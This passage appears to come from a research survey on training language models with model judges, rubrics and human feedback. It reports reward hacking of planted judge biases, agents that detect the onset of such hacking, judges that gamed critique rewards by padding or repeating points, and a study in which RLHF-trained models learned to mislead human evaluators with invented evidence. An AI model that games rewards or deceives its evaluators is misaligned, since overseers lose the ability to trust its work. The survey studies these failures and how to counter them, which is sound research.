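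After finding a bias, the actor exploited it faster if it could easily produce the favored feature. When asked, Qwen3-4B could produce the required format only 66% of the time, but each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. It exploited the format bias most slowly.

Training raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean score but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

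### Detecting the start of hacking

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, then searches for the step where the change began.

The best version missed the reference starting points by a total of 120 steps over six runs, an average of 20 per run. One run with a gradual start accounted for 82 of those steps. Versions of the coding agent Claude Code missed by totals of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time found no hacking in three of the six runs.

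Every run here contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had one planted bias, while an ordinary judge may have many overlapping ones.

The clean score in these experiments is itself a rubric score, so the set-up can't reveal rubric failure. Including both failures requires another term:

judge's score − true quality = (correct rubric score − true quality) + (judge's score − correct rubric score)

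The first bracket is rubric failure and the second is verifier failure. Better judges can shrink the second bracket but leave the first unchanged.

### Training with more than one judge

Using several judges is a remedy for verifier failure, because an answer that fools one judge may not fool another. *Judging the Judges* tested this by using different judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' questions and rubrics.

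| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained actor) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

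Averaging two judges' scores worked worse than using the better judge alone. The improvement came from ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. Each such answer receives the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from it.

The best method also gives more weight to more confident judges. It uses the probabilities that each judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 to calculate the expected rating and its variance, and sets the judge's weight to 1 ÷ (1 + variance).

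Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. The other judge is evenly split between 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55. The two judges' expected ratings differ by 1.1 points, just under the limit of 1.2 used for medicine, so the answer counts.

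The evidence for this method is uneven. The researchers chose the limit using part of HealthBench itself, and the score changed a lot depending on it. In that test, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. These swings suggest that chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gain. In science, the best pair scored 0.412 on GPQA-Diamond and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant over five training runs.

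In medicine, GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the final grader, although the method still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers. Using two judges doesn't correct a bias they share, and because every judge uses the same rubric, it doesn't make up for anything the rubric omits. Dropping cases where the judges disagree can also remove those in which only one judge detected a dangerous error.

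### Predicting the first weakness

Researchers may be able to fix a judge's weakness before an actor finds it. Lyu and colleagues, whose work on judge accuracy appeared in the previous section, proposed a way to predict which weakness that will be:

exposure = how often the actor produces a kind of bad answer × how often the judge accepts it

A kind of bad answer can be the greater danger even if the judge is better at rejecting it, because the actor may produce it more often. Suppose a training step has 256 answers. If the actor produces one kind of bad answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the actor receives about six rewards for it. If the actor produces another kind only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the actor receives about one.

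Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and exposure identified the first exploited weakness in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six, and the actor's tendency alone in two. The researchers recorded their predictions before training for ten further runs and were right in nine.

Blocking the weakness that the actor had exploited before didn't make the judge safe. In two runs with that weakness blocked, the actor exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. Exposure is also a poor predictor of which weakness will dominate later in training.

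The method addresses only verifier failure, and Lyu and colleagues tested it on mathematics, not on rubrics. Their small actor produced these bad answers so rarely that the researchers first had to fine-tune it on examples. The method also requires a list of possible weaknesses to measure, so it can't detect one that nobody has thought of.

### Changing the rubric during training

When rubrics fail, the criteria need to change with what the actor has learned to do. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to search for sources and write research reports with citations, and updated the rubrics as it learned.

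Each question starts with criteria that GPT-4.1 writes after a web search. During training, GPT-4.1 compares the actor's latest answers and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the actor has found, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on each criterion. The method discards new criteria on which all answers score the same and, from the rest, keeps a limited number whose scores vary most between answers.

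In a demonstration with a single question, some answers contained irrelevant computer code, which no one had anticipated in the original rubric. After the method added a criterion against such code, it became less common. In a larger comparison, training with fixed rubrics lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time.

Searching the web before writing the rubric helped too. After 500 training steps, the trained model averaged 56.7 over four benchmarks with search-based rubrics, 55.6 with rubrics written from a model's memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric for every question. Its average before this training was 54.7.

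New criteria can penalise only flaws that the rubric writer identifies. The selection rule also removes any criterion that gives every answer to a question the same score, so a criterion against padding has to be added before all the answers become equally padded.

Changing the rubric also doesn't fix verifier failure. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on outside benchmarks. They suspect that the models had partly adapted to the training judge's preferences.

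*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive method that hides a random 30% or 50% of the criteria during training, hiding the same ones for every answer in a group. In tests on models from 1.7B to 8B, this reduced the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, with no measurable loss on the original tasks. Hiding criteria makes it harder for an actor to specialise in particular ones, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

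Researchers can directly penalise a flaw that they know the rubric omits. In *Judging the Judges*, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that gain may have come from the test's length limit, which cut off long answers. One way to look for less obvious omissions is to derive criteria from human critiques, which the next section discusses.

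## Human critiques as a check on a judge's reasons

A judge can pick the better of two answers for a bad reason, and its verdict alone won't show this. Researchers can compare the judge's reasons with critiques written by people, which can serve as a rough answer key. Two methods from 2026, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, train judges this way, both using a collection of human critiques called HelpSteer3.

### Who wrote the critiques

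*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA had more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries critique language models' answers to requests. The requests came from real conversations with ChatGPT and covered general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. A range of other models wrote two answers to each request. Annotators for science and programming needed a relevant degree or work experience. All annotators could check facts online but couldn't use language models.

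Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers. Each critique had to be two to ten sentences long and begin by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. A separate group of annotators then edited some of the answers to follow the critiques. After filtering, the collection had critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

The annotators often disagreed. For each answer, the researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings were closest, because outliers in an early sample tended to be mistaken. They dropped the answer if even those three ratings were far apart, such as "slightly" and "perfectly" helpful. The published critiques therefore show more agreement than the annotators had, and the filter would also remove the critique of a lone annotator who noticed a real error. Annotators who agree on a rating may still have different reasons for it, and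 the researchers kept three critiques partly because different people notice different problems.

Some editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected samples of these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. They suggest that editors had a motive to overlook serious problems because these take more work to fix.

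### Separate models for feedback and editing

Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write critiques like the annotators' and another to edit answers. At first, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Human editors keep most of the original text, so copying is an easy way to imitate them. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer edits that followed the critiques over edits that ignored them or changed nothing. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

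The feedback model writes ten critiques of an answer to help improve it. The system discards any that call the answer perfect and passes up to three of the rest to the edit model. The table shows results for answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Language models score both benchmarks. Arena Hard has the more difficult requests.

| Set-up | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
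| Original answer | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Model criticises and edits its own answer | 84.6 | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 87.0 | 62.8 | 2,614 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 | 2,284 |
| Edit model trained without critiques or reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 67.4 | 2,534 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the critiques, which raised the score by 1.9 points on the difficult requests and lowered it by 3 points on the easier ones. The Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is only modest evidence that critiques help with difficult requests. The untrained model's critiques of its own answers were four to five times as long as the trained feedback model's and often asked for more detail, which explains the long answers in the second row.

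Generating more drafts and critiques raised the Arena Hard score to 92.7, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 92.3 at the time. In a small test of a scaled-up version, human evaluators preferred the improved answer on 16 requests and the original on 7, and rated them about the same on 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

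A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Researchers usually train it by rewarding only the verdict. This works less well than rewarding the final answer to a mathematics problem, because a guess between two options is right half the time.

Suppose a judge understands the difference between the answers in 50 of 100 pairs and guesses on the rest. It will get about 75 verdicts right, and about a third of those will be lucky guesses. Training then reinforces the critiques that accompanied the lucky guesses as strongly as the sound ones. In mathematics, a guess rarely matches the answer key, so a right answer is much better evidence of sound reasoning.

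Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reached the right verdict but gave a flawed critique. They compared the judges' critiques with human critiques from the HelpSteer3 project and called a judge's critique flawed if it shared too few of the human critique's main points. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of right verdicts from gemini-2.5-pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from RM-R1, a 7B model trained as a judge. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

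In one of their examples, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers answer A, reasoning that both answers are accurate but A is better structured. The human critic also prefers A, but because B contains historical errors, such as attributing the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. An actor that revised B according to the judge's critique would improve the structure but leave the errors.

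The percentages depend on treating the human critique as the standard, so a judge that gives a valid reason the annotator didn't mention counts as flawed. The mathematics test compared reasoning with a full reference solution, so the two tasks differ in more than the number of possible answers. And gemini-2.5-pro made all the comparisons, including those of its own critiques.

### Comparing critiques instead of asking for an opinion

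A simpler approach would be to ask another model whether a critique is sound. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. They also had the same models compare the main points of each critique with those of a human critique. The table shows how many labels each method matched.

| Model doing the check | Asked directly | Compared with human critique |
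|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| gpt-5-mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Comparison worked better for every model, and it helped the weaker models most. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it had a reference solution. But the test had only 49 critiques, so the 95% confidence interval for gpt-5-mini, which checked 42 correctly, runs from about 73% to 93%.

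The training method, RM-NLHF, uses gpt-5-mini to compare the judge's critique with the human one. The model first checks whether the judge has padded its critique by repeating the same point, and if so, it sets the overlap to zero. Otherwise it picks out the core points in both critiques, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the verdict alone. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a dangerous instruction, only that error counts on the human side. Two points match only if they make the same claim about the same answer.

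The overlap is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that match) with recall (the share of the human points that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the human critique has two core points and the judge's has three. If one point matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.4. If two match, it is 0.8. The reward is then:

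- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and the F1 score is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the F1 score is above 0.5

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The bonus lets training distinguish good critiques from poor ones even when every verdict in a GRPO group is right. A judge with the wrong verdict can't earn the bonus. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques in the earlier measurements, so any apparent match is probably an error by the comparing model.

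The researchers first measured overlap by recall alone. The judge learned to list as many criticisms as possible, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. When they used F1 scores instead, judges trained for a long time repeated one criticism many times, so the researchers added a check for repetition.

### Predicting the bonus where no human critique exists

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set had human critiques. For the others, RM-NLHF uses a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the request, both answers and the judge's critique, but no human critique. MetaRM is trained to predict the rewards that the comparison method gives on the pairs with human critiques.

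On any other pair, the judge's reward for a right verdict is 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is larger. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, regardless of the prediction.

A fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training, so the researchers update it at every step with new critiques from the judge. In a smaller experiment, these updates raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 54.9 to 55.5 for one model and from 62.7 to 63.6 for another. A simpler method, which gave the bonus only to pairs with human critiques, did worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

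In the main experiment, adding the critique reward raised a 7B judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) Removing the rule against bonuses for wrong verdicts lowered the 7B judge's average to 62.8%. A 32B judge trained with the full method averaged 73.0%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5.

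The effect on the judge's usefulness was clearer than on its accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the 7B judge to train an actor for 100 steps and compared it with an actor trained by a judge that had learned from verdicts alone. The first actor won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four model evaluators, and its answers were shorter.

They also tested the critiques as advice for revising programs. They gave an editor, gemini-2.5-pro, two draft programs and a critique, and told it to change only what the critique called for. The resulting programs passed all their tests on 87.2% of problems with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's, a difference of eight problems out of 164. These results come from running the programs, so they don't depend on a model's opinion.

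### EnGRICH: marking each point

RM-NLHF turns a detailed human critique into a single bonus, which doesn't indicate which point the judge missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the points separate and uses two helper models during training, a rubric writer and a verifier.

The rubric writer reads a request and two answers, then lists one to five keypoints that a good critique should cover. Each keypoint is a specific claim that the verifier can look for in the judge's critique. To train the rubric writer, the researchers had Qwen3.7-Max turn human critiques into such lists.

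In one example from the verifier's instructions, the keypoint is that answer B gives 3009.6 for 50 × 4.18 × 12, when the product is 2508. The verifier marks the keypoint as:

- matched, if the critique identifies the wrong product and gives 2508
- missing, if the critique only complains that B lacks detail
- incorrect, if the critique calls B's calculation right

If m keypoints match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is:

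Keypoint-F1 = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a list has five keypoints, and the judge's critique matches three, misses one and gets one wrong. The score is 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If the judge had left out the point it got wrong, the score would be 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and if it had got that point right, the score would be 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89. A critique therefore scores higher for leaving a point out than for making a false claim about it.

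A right verdict earns 1 plus half this score, or about 1.33 in the first case. A wrong verdict earns 0, as in RM-NLHF.

### A judge that revises its own critique

The keypoints also help when the judge gets all eight verdicts in a group wrong. Every attempt then earns 0, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. EnGRICH shows the judge the critique from one attempt, picked at random, along with the keypoints and their marks. The judge then writes a new critique and verdict. The prompt doesn't reveal which answer people preferred or that the first verdict was wrong, so the judge can't simply reverse its verdict.

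If the new verdict is right, the revised attempt replaces the original. With a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67, it gets a reward of 1.33, while the other seven attempts get 0. EnGRICH subtracts the group mean of 0.17 without dividing by the standard deviation, so the revised attempt has an advantage of about +1.17 and the others have −0.17. Training then makes the revised critique more likely given the original request alone, so the finished judge works without the keypoints or the helper models.

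### From 12,000 critiques to 60,000 pairs

The training data contained 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a record of which answer was better. The rubric writer learns from both sets while the judge trains. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its keypoints rank the judge's attempts in the same order as the human-derived list does. On the other pairs, the reward depends only on whether its keypoints score attempts with right verdicts higher than attempts with wrong ones.

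Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with GRPO that rewards only verdicts and with their own run of RM-NLHF on the same data. The table gives scores on seven benchmarks for judges built from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

| Benchmark | 4B: verdicts only | 4B: RM-NLHF | 4B: EnGRICH | 12B: verdicts only | 12B: RM-NLHF | 12B: EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.7 |
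| RewardBench 2 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| RM-Bench | 73.8 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| SCAN-HPD | 74.6 | 75.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| HREF | 56.2 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| LitBench | 63.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| WQ-Arena | 56.1 | 57.0 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 65.9 | 66.2 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH came first on every benchmark, including LitBench and WQ-Arena, which test creative and general writing. RM-NLHF did about as well as training on verdicts alone, a weaker result than its developers reported. The developers used three times as many human critiques and different starting models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a bonus for overlap doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate.

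The critiques also improved with the keypoint score in the reward. The share of the 12B judge's correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques was 17.1%, compared with 25.8% without the score, on the same kind of test that RM-NLHF's developers used. For the 4B judge, the shares were 28.1% and 34.2%.

Training with the 12B EnGRICH judge raised an actor's score on IFEval from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with the verdict-only judge lowered it from 84.8% to 83.7%. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. The EnGRICH actor also scored highest on a creative writing benchmark, with 21.4 compared with 19.2 for the verdict-only actor, but a language model graded that benchmark.

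### How much the human critiques contribute

EnGRICH's gains come only partly from the human critiques. When the researchers stopped training the rubric writer after the initial stage, the 12B judge's average fell from 70.3 to 66.7, slightly below the result of training on verdicts alone. The 4B judge's average fell to 66.2, 0.3 points above training on verdicts alone. So the method depends heavily on the later training, in which four-fifths of the pairs have no human critique.

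Li and colleagues varied the number of pairs with human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preferences. The judge's accuracy and its own critiques both improved with more human critiques.

Both methods also use a language model to help turn the annotators' critiques into a reward. In RM-NLHF, it selects the essential human points and checks whether the judge has matched them. In EnGRICH, it converts the critiques into keypoints and provides the examples that train the verifier. Errors by this model can teach the judge something that no annotator wrote.

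### Valid points that nobody wrote down

A human critique of a few sentences can't list everything that matters about two answers, so RM-NLHF can penalise a judge for being more thorough than the annotator. Suppose the annotator names one serious error, and the judge finds the same error and adds three other valid, important points. Recall is 1 but precision is only 1/4, so the F1 score is 0.4 and the judge loses the bonus it would have earned by mentioning only the error.

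EnGRICH avoids this penalty because it scores only the keypoints on the list. If the list had one keypoint, the same critique would score 1. But the judge could add three false claims and still score 1, as long as none contradicted the keypoint. A critic trained this way could give an actor a mix of good and bad advice.

Using several annotators for each answer would make the lists more complete but multiply the cost. Human critiques may also transfer poorly between groups of people. Wang and colleagues warn that the HelpSteer3 critiques may not suit regions or cultures with different preferences. This matters less for a wrong calculation than for a condolence letter, where people may disagree about whether a joke is kind.

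### When models mislead the people who judge them

Human critics can also miss errors, especially in text from a model that has learned to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming task, then checked their decisions against known answers.

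After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, but on the reading questions they learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The evaluators had little time, so the figures don't measure how well experts would do with a whole day. However, annotators who grade thousands of answers also work quickly.

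Liu and colleagues' actor also deceived model judges, so replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues' debate training is one possible remedy, but they tested it only with a model judge. A later section describes another proposal, in which people judge critiques, or critiques of critiques, instead of the answers.

The HelpSteer3 annotators reviewed answers from models that hadn't been trained against them, so their critiques cover few answers designed to fool them. If an annotator misses a hidden error and prefers the faulty answer, a judge that finds the error and chooses the other answer earns 0 under both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH. If the annotator chooses correctly but misses an error in the losing answer, a judge that points out the error gains nothing under EnGRICH unless the rubric writer lists it, and may lose its bonus under RM-NLHF.

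## RELIEF: four sources of feedback on the same websites

The HelpSteer3 annotators read answers and wrote down what was wrong with them. People can also reveal a problem without describing it, for example by clicking a search button twice because nothing seems to happen. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of evidence with written comments and with critiques from models. Its method, RELIEF, turns feedback on websites into training data for the models that built them. One model revises all the websites under the same instructions, so only the feedback differs.

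### The websites and their critics

Two actors, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling-Small, each built one imitation of each of the same 100 real websites, for 200 imitations in total. Their instructions included typical tasks for each site and asked for realistic alternatives in the data, so that users would have to search and compare.

Each of 24 people, aged 19 to 31, then used 15 of the sites, with one task per site, while a browser extension recorded the screen. After dropping five recordings in which people strayed from the task, the researchers had 355 recordings, about seven and a half hours in total. They collected critiques from four sources:

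- Written comments: the participants watched their own recordings and wrote 341 comments.
- Recordings: Gemini 3.8, a model that can process video, watched the recordings and listed 585 problems.
- Computer-use agent: Gemini 3.8 Flash operated the websites itself, attempted 355 tasks and listed 544 problems.
- Code: Gemini 3.8 Flash read the source code without running the websites and listed 2,979 problems.

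The sources also noticed different things. The table shows the share of critiques, in per cent, in the six largest themes.

| Theme | Recordings | Written comments | Computer-use agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and results | 26.5 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 10.0 |
| Filters and sorting | 20.8 | 24.8 | 20.6 | 13.8 |
| Products and listings | 15.6 | 13.2 | 20.6 | 18.4 |
| Forms and inputs | 14.4 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
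| Cart and checkout | 9.1 | 19.6 | 7.6 | 18.0 |
| Navigation and links | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 9.5 |

The problems Gemini found in the recordings are more like the agent's list than like the comments from the people recorded. Participants wrote about the cart twice as often as Gemini did and mentioned search about half as often.

### From a revised website to a training example

Gemini 3.8 Flash revised each website, making the smallest changes that would address every problem on the list. This produces a better website but not yet an example the actor can learn from, because the reviser started with a finished website and the actor has to start with a request and a nearly empty project.

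RELIEF therefore rewrites the actor's original *trace*, the sequence of steps the actor took to build the website. It replays the trace, saves the code after each step that writes to a file, and compares the finished website with the revised one. For each changed line, it then edits the step that last wrote that line.

Suppose the actor wrote a search page in step 4 and changed its filter in step 9. The reviser later corrects the filter and adds a "no results" message. RELIEF puts the corrected filter into step 9 and the message into whichever step last wrote the neighbouring lines. If the reviser created a new file, RELIEF inserts, before the file's first use, the steps that created it. A final replay confirms that the new trace produces the revised website.

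The actor then learns to reproduce these traces through supervised fine-tuning. The traces keep the actor's original reasoning, which may no longer match the edited code. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of each actor for each source of feedback.

The final replay also doesn't test whether the revision is an improvement. In *WebWorld* (2026), by contrast, a model criticises and revises a web page, and the revision becomes training data only if a browser check shows that it makes progress on the target and that everything verified earlier still works. Without this check, the gain for a 9B model nearly disappeared, even with the same amount of training data.

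### Good repairs, poor lessons

Li and colleagues measured the value of each source twice. First, a computer-use agent from OpenAI attempted 100 tasks on 37 of the websites before and after revision. After training, each actor built 14 new websites without feedback, and the agent attempted 184 tasks on them. Six human evaluators also compared pairs of the new websites and chose the one in each pair that better supported a task.

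The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the human ratings as Elo scores, which rise with wins and fall with losses. The five ratings for each actor should average 1000, and the approximate ratings for written comments were calculated from that average.

| Feedback | Inkling: repaired sites | Inkling: after training | Inkling: human rating | Qwen: repaired sites | Qwen: after training | Qwen: human rating |
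|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 78.8 | 997 | 94 | 83.7 | 1007 |
| Code | 86 | 71.7 | 974 | 97 | 83.2 | 982 |
| Computer-use agent | 86 | 82.6 | 1003 | 95 | 89.7 | 997 |
| Recordings | 85 | 84.8 | 1023 | 94 | 90.8 | 1014 |
| Written comments | 83 | 75.5 | about 1003 | 93 | 86.4 | about 1000 |

Code critiques led to the best repairs for Qwen, and tied with the agent's critiques for the best repairs for Inkling. But training on the repairs from code critiques lowered Inkling's completion rate by 7 points and left Qwen's almost unchanged. Feedback from recordings did not improve the completion rate of Qwen's existing websites, but training with it produced the best of the trained versions of both actors.

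The experiment doesn't show why this reversal happened. Many code critiques may have concerned faults specific to one website, so fixing them would have taught the actor little about building the next. Code critiques also led to the largest revisions, so their traces probably contained the most code that the actor hadn't chosen and that its reasoning didn't explain.

Research on medical questions with images supports the idea that a repair should suit the model that learns from it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedEvo*, had a stronger model find the first serious error in a failed answer and give a hint without revealing the solution. The actor kept its reasoning up to that point and wrote the rest again. A correct repair entered the training data only if the actor found it neither too easy nor too improbable, which the researchers measured partly with this gap:

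gap = average loss per token on the repaired text − average loss per token on the original text

Loss is higher when the actor assigns the text a lower probability. The gap had to be between 0.02 and 0.30. Training on the selected repairs and initially correct answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy from 65.57% to 69.12%, compared with 66.93% after training on a teacher model's solutions. Wang and colleagues also concluded that a successful repair isn't necessarily a useful training example. In the TAISCORE experiments, a critique's usefulness likewise depended on the actor.

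### How firm the ranking is

The evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the results after training, because the differences between repairs were small. In the repairs, code critiques beat recordings by one task in 100 for Inkling and by three in 100 for Qwen. After training, recordings led by 24 tasks out of 184 for Inkling and by 14 for Qwen.

Even these gaps are less certain than they look, because the 184 tasks come from only 14 websites. With about 13 tasks per site, one badly built website could account for most of Qwen's gap. It could also account for most of the gains from recordings over the untrained actors, which were 11 tasks for Inkling and 13 for Qwen. However, the four sources finished in the same order for both actors, which would happen only one time in 24 if the orderings were random.

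The human ratings show the same pattern but are also uncertain. Under the scoring rule, beating an equally rated opponent adds 2 points. Inkling's rating of 1023 therefore reflects roughly 12 to 15 more wins than losses in 80 comparisons, and Qwen's 1014 reflects roughly 7 to 9 more. The confidence intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as a definitive ranking. A website that failed to compile automatically lost to one that compiled, so the ratings don't measure usability alone.

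The sources also differed in how much feedback they gave. Gemini found 1.7 times as many problems in the recordings as the participants wrote down. Revisions based on the recordings added about twice as many lines of code as those based on written comments for Qwen (365 compared with 188), and 1.6 times as many for Inkling. This may be part of why recordings beat written comments. But more feedback wasn't always better, since code critiques were by far the most numerous and gave the worst results. Using the same number of problems per website from each source would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the amount of feedback.

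### What counts as human feedback

In three of the four conditions, a Gemini model identified the problems, using source code in one, its own attempt at a task in another and a person's attempt in the third. Replacing the code with the model's own attempt raised the trained actors' results by 20 tasks for Inkling and 12 for Qwen. Replacing the model's attempt with a person's added only 4 more tasks for Inkling and 2 for Qwen. Most of the benefit seems to come from evidence of the website in use, whether by the model or a person.

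The human ratings suggest a larger role for people than task completion does, since recordings scored 20 and 17 points above the agent's critiques. Task completion may understate that role because another computer-use agent did the testing, and websites that suit agents may not suit people equally well.

The best source therefore combined human behaviour with a model's interpretation of it. Li and colleagues don't report how often participants agreed with the problems Gemini inferred from their recordings. A long pause, for example, could mean either confusion or careful reading.

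Written comments, the purely human source, did worse than recordings on every measure except the static code checks. Lack of expertise may be part of the reason, since only a quarter of the participants had professional experience in web design. However, *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that shares an author with RELIEF, found a similar weakness in comments from professionals. In that study, 21 designers at Apple gave feedback on model-built screens in four ways. A model revised the screens when designers wrote comments or marked problem areas, and the designers made some revisions themselves.

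| Type of feedback | Number collected | Experts who agreed on the better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments attached to marked areas | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct edits by the designer | 64 | 76.1% |

Training on marked areas worked best, followed by direct edits. Training on comments without marks or on choices between screens gave no improvement or made the model slightly worse. Comments without marks tended to be general, such as a complaint about poor "information hierarchy", while marked ones asked for specific changes such as larger text. Gemini's critiques of the recordings had to cite the moment when each problem occurred, which may have helped the reviser in the same way.

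Human comments can also get a poor result because the evaluator is flawed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and had models revise them with and without simulated user feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% of the errors on its own and 77.9% with feedback. Feedback from real users' conversations raised its success rate from 26% to 53%.

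The researchers then selected cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed answer in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. The second figure is less reliable, because the model that decided whether an answer was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations. Still, a judge that misses the same problems as the actor can make useful human feedback look worthless. RELIEF also used human evaluators, and written comments ranked below recordings in their evaluations too.

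### Learning from behaviour

Behaviour is attractive as feedback because users produce it without extra effort. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of paid workers reading chatbot answers. Models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time. Adding the behavioural data raised accuracy to 61%, and to 64% when the researchers kept only the 50 most informative features. They chose those features using all the data, including the test cases, so the 64% is probably too high.

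Chang and colleagues then used predicted preferences to train eight small models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models on a 10-point scale. Training on predictions that used mouse movements but not gaze raised scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.11 for training on the preferences that workers had stated. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19. The predictions had an advantage over the stated preferences because only the predictions came with confidence levels that the training could use.

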